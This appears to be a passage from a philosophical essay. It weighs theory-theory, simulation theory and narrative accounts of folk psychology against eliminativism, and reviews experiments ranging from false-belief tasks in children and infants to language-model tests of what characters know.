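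The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki calls this kind of influence mindshaping, which he takes to include imitation and teaching. He argues that without it, people's minds could differ in so many ways that working out what anyone was thinking would be an impossibly large task. *Enculturating folk-psychologists*, another paper by McGeer, likewise attributes people's success in reading minds largely to their success in shaping them.

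*Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?*, from Cognition and Culture, points out that mindshaping can come first only if it does not depend on mindreading. A child can imitate her father without knowing what he thinks, but a father who wants to correct his daughter's belief has to find out what she believes. Peters (2018), in *The complementarity of mindshaping and mindreading*, argues that the two work together, which is more plausible than giving either priority throughout. People also attribute mental states to animals without trying to shape their behavior, as when they say that a squirrel runs up a tree because it fears a dog. McGeer's explanation is that any animal that survives must behave roughly as a rational creature would, whether or not it regulates itself.

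A failed expectation means something different for a practice of this kind. Churchland's law about hope implies that a woman who gets the job she hoped for will be pleased. If she isn't, a theorist has a counterexample to explain. On McGeer's view, her friends will ask her what is wrong. She may say that she has just learned how long the hours are, or admit that she only ever wanted the job to please her parents. Either answer makes sense of her reaction without anyone having to revise a law.

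The practice as a whole could still fail. If what people said they believed and intended had no influence on what they did later, and if criticism never changed anyone's mind, there would be no point in holding people to their word. Psychologists could in principle discover this, so evidence could still count against folk psychology on the regulative view. People can also reject particular norms for reasons unrelated to truth. McGeer mentions norms about gender and race that do harm even though people conform to them.

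### Rosenberg's attack on stories about motives

The philosopher Alex Rosenberg agrees with Hutto that people constantly tell stories about motives, but he thinks that the theory comes first and that it is false. In a 2018 essay for Time, he described a nearly innate theory of mind in which pairs of beliefs and desires cause behaviour. He argued that children need this theory to learn language and that it drives them to turn events into stories. Hutto reverses this order, since children need a good deal of language before they can follow the stories in his account.

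Rosenberg thinks the theory evolved because it was good enough to predict the behavior of a few people nearby over short periods. Historians apply it to people they have never met, and Rosenberg told New Humanist (2018) that their explanations have a chance of being right only if the theory is at least roughly true.

Rosenberg's evidence against everyday mental-state attribution comes mainly from research on memory and navigation, especially in rats. Neuroscientists can reconstruct a map of a rat's surroundings from the firing of its neurons, but Rosenberg says in Marshall's interview *How History Gets Things Wrong* that the rat does not consult a map. Its neurons all send the same kind of signal, and its behaviour depends on which neurons fire and where their signals go. Rosenberg concludes that the signals are not about anything, and that the same must be true in human brains, which have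 the same kinds of parts. On this view, the Kaiser had no beliefs or desires about how things would turn out when he promised to support Austria in 1914, so historians who debate what he was thinking are looking for something that never existed.

Rosenberg sees historians' continuing disagreement about what caused the First World War as a symptom of this mistake. That is weak evidence, because people can disagree for a century about a question that has an answer. The argument from neurons is also incomplete, because the switches in a computer all work alike whether they are storing a poem or a bank balance.

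Rosenberg answers that a computer's states are about something only because people interpret them. His example is Watson, the IBM system that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* If brain states also needed an interpreter, the interpreter's brain states would need another, and so on without end. Rosenberg escapes the regress by denying that anything in the brain has content. But the regress starts only if content always requires an interpreter, which some philosophers deny. Karen Neander, whose work Rosenberg recommends although she disagrees with him, explains a state's content by its biological function.

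Hutto can accept much of what Rosenberg says about rats. According to the 2010 review, he denies that a rat needs any states with content to find its way by landmarks. He thinks content arrives with language, so findings about rats would not settle what is true of people who can talk. Rosenberg would reply that learning to talk does not produce a new kind of neuron. They therefore disagree about whether taking part in a language can give a person's states content that no study of single neurons would reveal.

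Imaz-Sheinbaum and Roth (2020), in *The End of Histories?*, object to a different step, Rosenberg's assumption that narrative history has to base its explanations on folk psychology. A historian can tell how a port declined as its river silted up without mentioning anyone's motives. Their objection may save some narrative history, but it does not help Hutto, whose stories are about people's reasons.

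### Hutto on eliminativism

Hutto says in a footnote to *The Narrative Practice Hypothesis* that folk psychology cannot usefully be compared with what a scientific psychology promises, and he does not try to defend it as a good theory. As his encyclopedia entry with Ravenscroft explains, theory-theorists assume that folk psychology and scientific psychology both aim to give causal explanations of behaviour. Judged by that aim, folk psychology seems to compare poorly, but it need not be judged that way if it has a different purpose.

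Hutto (2013), in *Fictionalism about folk psychology*, also rejects saving beliefs by calling them useful fictions, even when that proposal is based on the idea that folk psychology is a narrative practice. He resists the suggestion, which he associates with Dennett, that beliefs are real but less so than physical things. He advises defenders of folk psychology to make no such concessions and to show that the eliminativist's threats are unjustified.

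Hutto makes a strong case about the origin and main use of the practice, but he does not show that the explanations people give are safe from refutation. He himself writes of the beliefs and desires that were responsible for an action. The man who left the party means that he would probably have stayed if he had not felt insulted. If neuroscientists found that nothing like that feeling played any part in his leaving, his explanation would be false, even if he had learned to give such explanations from fairy tales.

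## What experiments show about how people understand minds

Theory-theorists and simulationists can both explain a correct prediction, so researchers have learned more from wrong ones. Stich and Nichols argued that people who simulate others should reproduce human quirks they have never heard of, just as a model plane in a wind tunnel shows effects that nobody understands. People who rely on a theory, they argued, will miss any quirk the theory omits.

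Social psychology offers several possible cases of behavior that people fail to predict by imagining themselves in the situation. In one study, shoppers rated a row of identical garments and strongly preferred the ones furthest to the right. Nearly all of them denied that position had influenced them. People can easily imagine themselves in the shop, but few who do so expect this result.

### The lottery tickets

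In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer reported an experiment that Stich and Nichols later made famous among philosophers. She sold one-dollar tickets for a football pool in an insurance office, letting some buyers choose their ticket and giving others no choice. The day before the game, she asked how much they would want to sell their tickets back. Buyers who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for those who had not. When Stich described the experiment to large classes of students, almost none of them predicted the difference.

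Simulationists replied that the students had started from poor inputs. The students had heard about both groups, while each buyer knew only his own situation, and they spent only a minute or two imagining events that had taken several days. Nichols, Stich and colleagues accepted the criticism in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation* and designed a fairer test. Thirty people each received a ticket for a $30 lottery, and half of them chose theirs from three tickets. They all then spent five minutes judging whether sentences were grammatical. When asked to name a selling price, those who had no choice of ticket wanted $1.60 on average, and those who had a choice wanted $6.29.

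The researchers then showed 77 observers a film of one person going through this procedure. Some saw him choose his ticket and others saw him receive one. On average, observers predicted a selling price of $7.82 if he had chosen the ticket and $9.37 if he had not. After the researchers discarded predictions above $15, the averages were $4.62 and $3.47. Neither difference was statistically significant. The observers came from the same population as the sellers and had seen everything that happened, so simulation should have worked. If they relied instead on a theory that left out the effect of choosing, that would explain why they failed.

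The same observers correctly predicted 84 per cent of the person's judgments about grammar. Nichols and colleagues thought that people might well make such predictions by simulation, as the psychologist Paul Harris had suggested.

Anton Kühberger, Perner and two colleagues then tried and failed four times to reproduce the difference in selling prices. They concluded that it depended on some unknown combination of factors and was a poor test of simulation. Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, answered that their own sellers had shown the effect. They argued that someone who watched the film and used simulation should have been able to predict it, however hard it was to reproduce.

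That answer assumes that something in the film caused the high prices. With only fifteen sellers in each group, a few people with unusual ideas about their tickets could have produced the difference by chance, and observers could not predict a chance difference by simulating the sellers. Later evidence makes chance a more likely explanation. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, using plans fixed in advance. In one, people either chose or were given a number from 1 to 6 and could bet up to 50 cents on it. Both groups bet 21 cents on average. Choice rarely made people feel luckier, and when it seemed to, it was because some participants already thought certain options were luckier and picked them when they could.

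Klusowski and colleagues measured bets and confidence, not selling prices. They suggest that Langer's buyers may have asked for more to sell a ticket they had picked because they liked it or expected to regret giving it up. So the difference in prices may sometimes be real. But an observer who predicts no difference may be right about most people, and the lottery experiment is no longer strong evidence against simulation.

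### Mugs and electric shocks

Nichols and colleagues had a better case in the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more once one owns it. Loewenstein and Adler (1995) showed students a mug with their university's logo. About half the students imagined owning it and said how much money they would want in exchange. Then everyone received a mug and answered the same question, this time for real money. In one group, the students predicted an average price of $3.73 but asked for $5.40 minutes later. Students who had made no prediction asked for more still, $6.46.

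These students were predicting their own reactions, so the error cannot come from a difference between two minds. A simulationist has to say that imagining ownership does not produce the attachment that owning produces. Short and Riggs (2016) develop a general defence along these lines in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*. They argue that a person making a prediction is usually calm, so she does not feel the pressure that would trigger her own biases.

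Their main example is Stanley Milgram's experiment on obedience. An experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. Of 40 participants, 26 continued to the strongest shock. Milgram had described the experiment in full to 14 Yale students, and none predicted that more than 3 people in 100 would go that far. Even observers who watched from hiding could hardly believe what they saw. Many participants were under extreme strain, which neither the students nor the observers felt.

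This is a plausible explanation of the students' mistake, but it removes some of simulation's appeal. Simulation was supposed to let people predict others by drawing on quirks of their own minds that they knew nothing about. If the effects of authority and ownership disappear when people only imagine a situation, they will often have to know about those effects and correct for them. The theory-theorist's explanation is not much more informative, since any failed prediction can be blamed on a gap in the predictor's theory. The mug and shock experiments count against the claim that people predict one another by accurate simulation, but they do not show that people were using a theory instead.

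### Errors that lean one way

In *Against simulation*, Saxe (2005) looked for errors that a gap in knowledge could not explain. When asked where an inner tube will land after it leaves a spiral water slide, many people draw a path that keeps curving in the same direction, and almost nobody draws one that curves the opposite way. Someone who tested a scale model of the slide might also make mistakes, but these would scatter around the right answer. Saxe concluded that people hold a definite but false theory of motion, and argued that they make the same sort of error about minds.

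Her best example is an experiment by the psychologist Ted Ruffman. A child and an adult sit before two dishes, one holding red and green beads and the other only yellow. Someone moves a bead from the first dish into a bag, and only the child knows that it is green. The experimenter asks what colour the adult thinks the bead is. Four-year-olds overwhelmingly answer that the adult thinks it is red, and none say yellow.

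If these children were simulating the adult properly, they would conclude that she cannot tell what colour the bead is. If they failed to set aside their own knowledge, they would say she thinks it is green. Saxe explains their answer by a rule in their theory of mind: someone who does not know something will be wrong about it. Short and Riggs think that simulation can produce the same answer in a child with limited processing capacity, but Saxe's explanation is simpler and predicts the colour the children choose. Ruffman's result supports theory-theory more clearly than the lottery-ticket findings do.

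Adults also seem to rely on general beliefs about people. In a study by Kruger and Gilovich, married people rated how often they were responsible for good and bad events in the marriage, and predicted how their spouses would answer. They claimed responsibility for good and bad events about equally, but expected their spouses to claim more of the credit and less of the blame. Students who did not know the couples expected even more self-serving answers. The spouses would have predicted better if they had used their own answers as a guide, so they were probably applying the common belief that people flatter themselves.

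Other errors favour simulation. People tend to credit others with their own knowledge, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge, and Saxe granted that simulation explains this easily. A simulator starts from her own beliefs and may not adjust them enough. Short and Riggs also cite a study in which researchers asked students to walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "REPENT". Those who agreed thought 60 per cent of other students would agree too, and those who refused thought only 27 per cent would.

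The curse of knowledge may be weak in adults, though. Birch and Bloom (2007) told adults about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister moves the violin and rearranges the containers, putting a red one where the blue one was. Readers who knew that the violin was in the red container put the chance that Vicki would look in the red container first at 34 per cent. Readers who knew only that it was in some other container put the chance at 23 per cent. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment seven times with a total of about 3,000 people. They estimated the difference at 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original. In two of the seven experiments, knowing that the violin was in a purple container also slightly raised people's ratings of the red one, which a simple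 failure to ignore one's own knowledge would not explain.

People make Ruffman's error and also project their own knowledge onto others, which is a good reason to prefer a mixed account. Simulation alone does not easily explain the first error, and a person who only applied a theory would have no special reason to make the second.

### Mirror neurons

Some neuroscientists thought they had found a mechanism for simulation in the brain. Mirror neurons, discovered in macaque monkeys, fire both when a monkey grasps something and when it sees another animal or a person do so. They respond differently to a real reach and a mimed one, even when a screen hides the end of the movement. Saxe objected that recognising a grasp falls far short of recognising a belief. She proposed testing whether the neurons would fire if the monkey saw someone take an apple away and an experimenter who had not seen this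 then reached for it.

She also argued from brain scans. Stories about what a character believes activate several brain areas, including one on each side where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Stories about a character's hunger or tiredness do not activate these areas, which lie outside the human mirror system. So mirror neurons are unlikely to explain how Anna's neighbour knows what she believes, although he might still simulate her with some other part of his brain.

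### Maxi's chocolate

In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the best-known experiment on how people understand minds. Children hear a story in which a boy called Maxi puts some chocolate in one cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to another. The experimenter then asks the children where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. This is a false-belief task, which tests whether someone can say what another person will do or think when that person is mistaken. None of the three-year-olds and youngest four-year-olds answered correctly in both of the stories used, but 57 per cent of children between four and six did, as did 86 per cent of those between six and nine.

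Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) combined 178 studies of false-belief tasks. Children of two and a half gave the wrong answer more than 80 per cent of the time. They were right about half the time at three years and eight months, and about three quarters of the time a year later. Some changes to the task, such as adding a motive of deception to the story or having the child help move the object, helped children of all ages but did not remove the difference between younger and older children. This suggests that the older ones understand something that the younger ones do not.

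*Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* challenges this interpretation. In its version of the task, children did not have to set aside anything they knew, and the younger children passed as often as the older ones. Three-year-olds may therefore understand false beliefs but fail the usual task because they cannot ignore where the chocolate really is. This would support simulationists, who expect children to have most trouble when they must set their own beliefs aside.

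The original results do not decide between theory-theory and simulation theory. Theory-theorists say that children acquire the concept of a false belief at about four, while simulationists say that children's imaginations become more flexible at that age. Davies judged both explanations acceptable. Stich and Nichols noticed that a child who fails still expects Maxi to look for the chocolate because he wants it, even though she may not want any, so she is not simply treating him as a copy of herself. Simulationists can describe this as pretending to have his desire but not his belief, and theory-theorists as having learned how desires work before learning where beliefs come from.

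Saxe thought that the order in which children develop these abilities favoured theory-theory. Two-year-olds can already reason about desires and perceptions that differ from their own, but they can't do the same for beliefs until at least a year later. Children have had both beliefs and desires all along, so if they understood others just by using their own minds, they might be expected to manage both at the same time. Simulationists can reply that some kinds of pretending are harder than others. For example, imagining that the chocolate is somewhere one knows it is not may be harder than imagining wanting broccoli.

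Children's reports of their own past beliefs provide a better test. In another well-known task, a child sees a sweet box, expects sweets, and finds a pencil inside. The experimenter asks her what she had thought was in the box and what a friend who has not looked inside will think. Goldman's version of simulation theory explains knowledge of others by introspection, so if it is right, children should be able to answer the question about themselves at a younger age. In an early study that Stich and Nichols describe, more than half of the children who were wrong about the friend remembered their own mistake. But across the studies that Wellman, Cross and Watson combined, children were no better at reporting their own false beliefs than other people's. This fits theory-theory, but Gordon can accept it too, since a child may have to simulate her earlier self to say what she used to think.

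### Seeing, hearing and working things out

Stich and Nichols's strongest developmental evidence came from experiments in 1988 by Wimmer and two colleagues, who asked children what another child knew. Two children sat on opposite sides of a closed box. One looked inside, or an experimenter whispered to her what it held. Most three-year-olds who watched from the other side said that she did not know what was in the box. They rarely made such errors about their own knowledge, and when asked, they confirmed that she had looked.

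Older children did better but made a different mistake. In one experiment, a child and another person agreed that a container held only chocolate nuts. The experimenter then moved one nut into a bag, out of the other person's sight, and told her that something from the container was now in the bag. She could therefore infer that it was a chocolate nut. Four-year-olds made this inference when they were in her position, but most said she knew what was in the bag only if she had seen the transfer. Six-year-olds mostly gave the right answer whether or not she had seen it.

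A child who had used her own reasoning to model the other person's would have answered correctly, since she could draw the conclusion herself and knew that the other person had the same information. The children seem instead to have followed a rule that people know what they have seen. This rule about minds is useful but too simple, as a theory-theorist would expect of a theory that a child is still learning. Three-year-olds also do not seem to know which sense provides which information. In an experiment by Burr and Hofer, they could not reliably say whether a puppet should look at a cup of water or touch it to find out if it was warm.

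These results are hard to explain if children understand knowledge only by simulation. They do not show how the same children predict decisions. A child could use a few rules to work out what another person knows, and then imagine what she would do if she knew only that much.

### Autistic children and pretend play

In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave a false-belief task to twenty autistic children, most of them with average or borderline intelligence, and sixteen failed. Nearly all of a group of children with Down's syndrome passed, although their measured intelligence was lower. Gordon and Goldman pointed out that autistic children also tend to do little pretend play, as one would expect if understanding a false belief requires pretending to have it.

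Leslie thought instead that both pretending and understanding beliefs require thoughts about how someone represents the world, such as the thought that Mommy is pretending the banana is a telephone. In his view, autistic children might have difficulty with such thoughts, which belong to a theory of mind. The experiment does not favour either Leslie's explanation or the simulationists'. Stich and Nichols noted that the four autistic children who passed could be more informative, because if any of them did not pretend, both Leslie and the simulationists would have a problem. But the researchers had not reported how these children played. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, advocates of neurodiversity also dispute the idea of a deficit, and regard autistic people's ways of thinking as different and not defective.

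### Infants who seem to understand false beliefs

For about twenty years, most psychologists thought that children could not understand false beliefs before the age of three or four. Then in 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported a study of fifteen-month-old infants, who were too young to answer a question about Maxi. The infants watched a woman hide a toy in a green box. In some cases the toy then moved to a yellow box while she could not see it. In those cases, the infants looked longer when she reached into the yellow box, where the toy was, than when she reached into the green one. Researchers usually interpret longer looking as surprise, so these infants seemed to expect the woman to act on a false belief.

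Two years later Southgate, Senju and Csibra showed two-year-olds a puppet taking a ball away while a woman's back was turned, and recorded where the children looked just before she reached for it. Seventeen of the twenty children looked first towards the place where she would have thought the ball was. Other studies followed, some with younger children. Hirshkowitz and Rutherford (2021), in *Longer looking to agent with false belief*, found that seven-month-olds, but not six-month-olds, looked longer at a character with a false belief about a ball than at one with a true belief.

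Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) reviewed such findings and took them as evidence that infants expect people to act consistently with their mental states. If they are right, the findings support the idea of an innate module for understanding minds. The child-scientist version of theory-theory would lose one of its main examples, that children discover at about four that beliefs can be false. The findings are less of a problem for Hutto, who already assumes that children have some grasp of belief when they first hear stories.

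Critics have doubted that the infants were thinking about beliefs. An infant might look longer just because she has not seen this woman, this toy and the yellow box together before. Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020), in *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, introduced a new person who had not seen the toy. Sixteen-month-old infants still expected her to act on the first person's belief, whether it was true or false. Someone who understood beliefs would know that the new person does not acquire the first person's belief just by entering the scene.

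Some infants seem to be influenced by what another person thinks even when they are only tracking an object. *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months* used changes in pupil size to measure where infants expected an object to be. Nine-month-olds made errors that reflected another person's perspective, while eighteen-month-olds remembered the right place whatever the other person believed. If the finding is sound, it counts against the idea that children begin by projecting their own view onto everyone and later learn to correct for differences. The youngest may instead have trouble keeping their own view separate from other people's.

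### The failed replications

Several research groups could not reproduce the study of the woman and the ball. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, 2018) reported two failed replications, the first with 48 children aged two to three and the second with 78 aged twenty-five months. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021) describes tests of 160 toddlers in two laboratories, using the original film and a team that included two of the original researchers. Only about half of these children looked to the right place even when they could predict the woman's action without considering her beliefs.

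If toddlers do not look ahead in the easy case, their behaviour in the hard case cannot show whether they understand false beliefs. The film was a poor test, so the failure removed a piece of evidence for early understanding without providing evidence against it.

The ManyBabies consortium, a network of more than 800 researchers founded in 2015, set out to design a better test. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the result. In pilot studies, both toddlers and adults looked ahead to where a character with a goal would go. The researchers then tested whether participants looked ahead differently when a character knew a fact than when she didn't, an easier question than whether toddlers understand false beliefs. The 703 adults clearly did, but the 521 toddlers, aged eighteen to twenty-seven months,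 did not, although the researchers had predicted that they would.

This is the best evidence so far that toddlers do not automatically keep track of what others know, but it is not decisive, because the researchers could not tell whether the toddlers lacked the ability or only failed to show it. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) explains why such results are hard to interpret. A large sample makes a small average effect easier to detect, but it does not make each infant's responses more consistent or show whether an infant looks at something because she is surprised, interested or confused.

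Experiments in which infants take part instead of watching may be more promising. *Infants Produce Optimally Informative Points* tested how eighteen-month-olds helped an adult choose between two containers. The infants pointed to the correct container more often when the adult was misinformed about where the object was than when she had no information. An uninformed adult will guess right half the time and a misinformed one will always choose wrongly, so the infants pointed more when their help made more difference.

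Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) offer a view that could accommodate both this result and the failures of three-year-olds. They propose that children first understand beliefs practically, by responding to a mistaken person they are dealing with, and can judge what somebody else thinks only once they reach preschool age. On their account, only this second ability resembles having a theory. If they are right, the question of whether small children understand false beliefs has no single answer. But nobody has yet shown that the practical ability is robust enough to support this division.

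### Adults without words for thinking

Stronger evidence about the role of language comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children had no common language until new schools began bringing them together in the late 1970s. They created a sign language, and younger pupils made it richer as they learned it. The first generation grew up with few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing.

In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, Pyers and Senghas (2009) gave first-generation adult signers and younger signers a false-belief task that required very little language. The adults used few mental-state signs and mostly failed, despite having lived and worked with other people for many more years than any four-year-old. The younger signers did much better. Two years later, the signers who had learned more ways of talking about mental states had also improved at the task.

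The groups were small, and the signers who learned new words may have had other new experiences at the same time. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that understanding false beliefs simply matures with age. It is also hard to reconcile with the simplest form of simulation theory, since these adults had decades of practice and their own minds to use as models. A theory-theorist can say that people learn much of their theory from what others tell them. Hutto can say that adults who rarely discussed what anyone thought had missed the practice that matters, though the study measured vocabulary, not experience of stories.

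The Nicaraguan adults must have managed ordinary life among people who were sometimes mistaken. Like the infants who point, they may have had a practical understanding of other people's mistakes that did not help them answer an explicit question about one.

### Differences between countries

Psychologists have also compared children in different countries using a series of tasks that Wellman and David Liu published in 2004. In one task, children judge whether two people can have different opinions about something when the children themselves don't know who is right. In another, they judge whether someone who has never looked in a drawer knows what is inside. Children in the United States usually pass the opinion task first. In a 2006 study in Beijing, Chinese children usually passed the knowledge task first. In a later comparison, Iranian children followed the Chinese order and Australian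 children followed the American one.

Researchers have suggested that parents in China and Iran talk more about what people know and less about individual opinions. Such differences are unsurprising if children learn about minds from evidence or conversation. They are harder to explain if an innate module unfolds in a fixed order, although a module that needs experience to trigger it might allow some variation.

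Children in all these places pass the false-belief task later than the questions about opinions and knowledge. In 2008, Liu and colleagues compared many studies of Chinese and North American children and found that performance improved with age in a similar way, but children in some communities began to pass two or more years later than children in others. So culture affects the order of some steps and the timing of others. These studies do not show that adults in different societies end up with different theories, which an argument against the universality of Lewis's platitudes would need to show.

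### Training children with stories and talk

In training studies, researchers decide what each child hears, so they can isolate the effect of talk in a way that comparisons between countries cannot. Lohmann and Tomasello (2003) worked with 138 three-year-olds who had failed a false-belief task. One group handled deceptive objects, such as a pen that looked like a flower, while an adult talked with them about what each object seemed to be and what it was. A second group heard sentences with mental verbs and "that" clauses, such as "She thinks that it is a flower." A third group had both kinds of training, and a fourth saw the objects with hardly any talk.

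Both kinds of talk helped, and children who had both improved most. Seeing the deceptive objects, such as a pen that looked like a flower, had no noticeable effect without the talk. If children learn about minds as scientists do, we might expect them to have learned something from the objects alone. But the children who improved could still have been learning a theory from what the adult told them.

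Hutto's hypothesis is a more specific claim about stories, and the most directly relevant result is mixed. Peskin and Astington (2004) had children of about five listen to picture books for four weeks. One group heard versions with many added words such as "think", "know" and "guess", while the other heard the same stories without them. Children in the first group used more of these words afterwards but did not understand them better, and the second group improved more at explaining false beliefs.

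Peskin and Astington concluded that children gain more by working out what characters think than by hearing it stated. This supports Tollefsen's doubt that children learn from the text itself, but it also agrees with Hutto's emphasis on adults who ask children why a character did something. An Italian study by Ornaghi and colleagues (2011) offers similar evidence. All the children, aged three and four, heard stories full of mental-state words, and those who then talked about the words in a group did better on several tests of understanding minds than those who went off to play.

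None of these studies tests whether children normally learn to understand people's reasons through stories. They mostly use false-belief tasks and vocabulary tests, which Hutto thinks measure only the ingredients of that understanding. A proper test would compare children who had heard many stories with children who had heard few, asking them to explain why someone acted in cases where they needed to combine a belief, a desire and something about the person's character.

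### Learning from text alone

Language models can help show how much people could learn about minds from language alone, since the models learn from text and have no social experience. Trott and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What Humans Know?*, gave GPT-3 short stories in which a character either did or did not see someone move an object. The model favoured the right location in 74.5 per cent of cases, compared with 82.7 per cent for human participants. Whether the character had seen the move affected both the model's answers and people's, but the effect on people was larger than the model's performance could explain.

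In 2026, Trott and others extended the test to 41 models with public weights. About a third of them were sensitive to what the character knew, and larger models were more sensitive. Again, none fully reproduced the human pattern. The model results also suggested something new about people, who, like the models, were more likely to attribute a false belief when a story said that a character "thinks" something than when it only described where he looked.

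Ordinary text therefore contains enough information for a learner to pick up a good part of what the false-belief task requires, and a child might do the same from conversation. But these models are trained on far more words than any child hears, so the experiment cannot show that children learn this way. A model's answers alone also do not show whether its success depends on something like a theory of belief stored in its weights or on the kind of similarity between cases that Hutto had in mind.

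## Whether beliefs are safe if everyday understanding is not a theory

The experiments suggest that people rely on a theory for only part of their everyday understanding of one another. Churchland's argument assumes a theory that could be false, so it may not apply to much of that understanding.

Gordon and Goldman thought that simulation theory defeated the argument altogether. Stich and Nichols rejected simulation theory, but in 1992 they agreed that this would follow if it were true. The reasoning goes like this:

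1. Eliminativists conclude that there are no beliefs because folk psychology, the theory that posits them, is radically false.
2. Folk psychology is whatever underlies people's everyday explanations of behaviour.
3. If simulation theory is right, what underlies those explanations is not a theory.
4. Something that is not a theory cannot be a false theory.
5. So the eliminativists' argument fails.

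Stich and Nichols found it ironic that eliminativists accuse ordinary people of holding a false theory that posits beliefs, while simulationists accuse eliminativists of holding a false theory that posits folk psychology.

Even if every step is right, the reasoning removes only one argument against the existence of beliefs and does not show that beliefs exist. Similarly, proving that nobody had ever held a theory of ghosts would not prove that ghosts exist. The reasoning also depends on the second step, which identifies folk psychology with a mechanism in the head.

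### A mechanism that makes no claims

Stich and Ravenscroft called this the internal reading of "folk psychology", and found that it could be a problem for eliminativists even if simulation theory is false. They borrowed a picture from a 1968 paper by Fodor, in which a little man in your head ties your shoes by following a book of instructions. Instructions can work well or badly, but they cannot be true or false. For some tasks the little man may need two books, one containing statements about a subject, such as the laws of physics, which could be false, and the other containing instructions for using those statements to solve problems.

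If Anna's neighbour understands her using two such books, the eliminativist can attack the statements. But the eliminativist has nothing to attack if the neighbour has only instructions, or if his ability depends on a neural network or a mental model that nobody could translate into sentences in a unique and well-motivated way. Stich and Ravenscroft concluded that eliminativists who adopt the internal reading are making a risky bet about how the brain stores information.

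The experiments with children are the best evidence for theory-theory, but they do not show that the children relied on something that could be true or false. Ruffman's four-year-olds, who said that an ignorant adult would think the green bead was red, may have stored the false claim that ignorant people are always wrong. But they would have given the same answer if they had followed an instruction to pick a wrong answer for anyone who does not know the right one, and an instruction is neither true nor false.

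Instructions are less safe than this suggests. Stich and Ravenscroft added in a footnote that rules may presuppose claims that could be false, though they thought the notion of presupposition needed more work. For example, the advice to sprinkle salt on the doorstep to keep demons out is neither true nor false, but it is pointless if there are no demons. Similarly, the instruction "Find out what she wants, and expect her to do what she thinks will get it" is useful as it stands only if she wants and thinks things. Beliefs would be safer from the eliminativist if everyday understanding relied on a network whose workings involve no notion of wanting or thinking.

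### The claims people accept

On the external reading, folk psychology consists of the platitudes people accept about minds, or of a theory that organizes and implies those platitudes. Stich and Ravenscroft pointed out that simulationists do not deny that people accept platitudes. Anna's neighbour may predict her behaviour purely by simulation and still agree, if asked, that people who want a beer typically order one. So if simulation theory is right, folk psychology still exists in the external sense, though not in the internal sense, and it could be badly wrong. The only consequence for eliminativists is that they must attack folk psychology in the external sense. Stich was giving up the conclusion he had drawn with Nichols two years earlier, and he credited Ravenscroft with changing his mind.

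This reply relies on the difference between how someone arrives at a claim and whether the claim is true. A farmer may predict rain from an ache in his knee. The ache is not a theory of the weather and cannot be false, but his prediction is false if no rain falls.

Stich and Ravenscroft conceded that the external target may not be unique, and they drew a comparison with grammar. Linguists who want only to organize speakers' judgments about which sentences are grammatical may find several equally simple grammars that imply the same judgments. Similarly, several theories might imply the same platitudes while using different abstract concepts, some of them unfamiliar to ordinary people. An eliminativist would most like to attack those deeper concepts, but he has no definite target if no single theory is the right one. The target may not be very interesting either, since the platitudes may have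 little to do with how people predict one another.

The eliminativist does not need a single theory to refute. If several theories all imply the same platitude about the mind, and that platitude is false, then all of those theories are false. The eliminativist's main difficulty is that the platitudes are such a good guide to behaviour. People who say they want a beer, for example, usually order one. The eliminativist has to deny that there is a state of wanting behind the order, and whether that denial is right depends on what people mean by "wanting".

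Pust (1999), in *External accounts of folk psychology, eliminativism, and the simulation theory*, rejected the reply. He argued that the bare collection of platitudes either cannot be a target or is no different from the theory that organizes them, and that whether this theory is open to criticism depends on internal factors. He concluded that eliminativists could not defend their view against simulation theory by attacking an external folk psychology.

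Pust's conclusion would be plausible if the meaning of an attribution depended partly on how people produce it. If Gordon is right, for example, someone who says that Smith believes Dewey won may not be describing any state of Smith's. But Gordon's account has trouble explaining what makes belief sentences true, as Davies argued. On more ordinary views of what these sentences mean, what the neighbour says, like what the farmer says, can be false however he arrived at it.

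### Why a concept may be enough

William Ramsey argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that eliminativists do not need everyday understanding to be a theory of any kind. They need only claim that people share a concept that sets requirements for what counts as a belief, and that nothing in the world comes close to meeting those requirements. He compares beliefs to cherubs, which presumably were never part of a quasi-scientific theory, but that is no reason to think cherubs might exist.

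Ramsey doubts that simulation theory threatens eliminativism much, since simulationists accept that people have mental concepts. Carruthers makes a related point in defence of theory-theory in *Simulation and Self-knowledge*. He allows that simulation may explain how people attribute beliefs and desires, but denies that it can be the fundamental basis of their conception of minds. If he is right, people must get their idea of belief from another source, and an eliminativist can attack the idea there.

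A simulationist might try to do without mental concepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on simulation, people can take on someone else's facial expression without identifying the emotion, which may influence what they decide when they imagine being in that person's place. They may also take on a desire without thinking of it as a desire. Someone who understood others only in this way would have no conception of the mind for an eliminativist to criticize. Small children may understand others this way, and adults may do so some of the time. But a doctor cannot report that a patient wanted the treatment stopped without using the concept of wanting.

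Ramsey's two claims keep eliminativism possible whichever account is right, but they do not make it more likely. Cherubs are easy to rule out because the concept is so specific: a cherub has to be a winged child, and nobody has ever found one. The less people require of a belief, the more likely it is that something about Anna will qualify. An eliminativist who no longer assumes that people hold a detailed theory of mind therefore has to show that the everyday concept of belief is demanding for some other reason. The most obvious candidate is the idea that a belief is an inner cause of behaviour.

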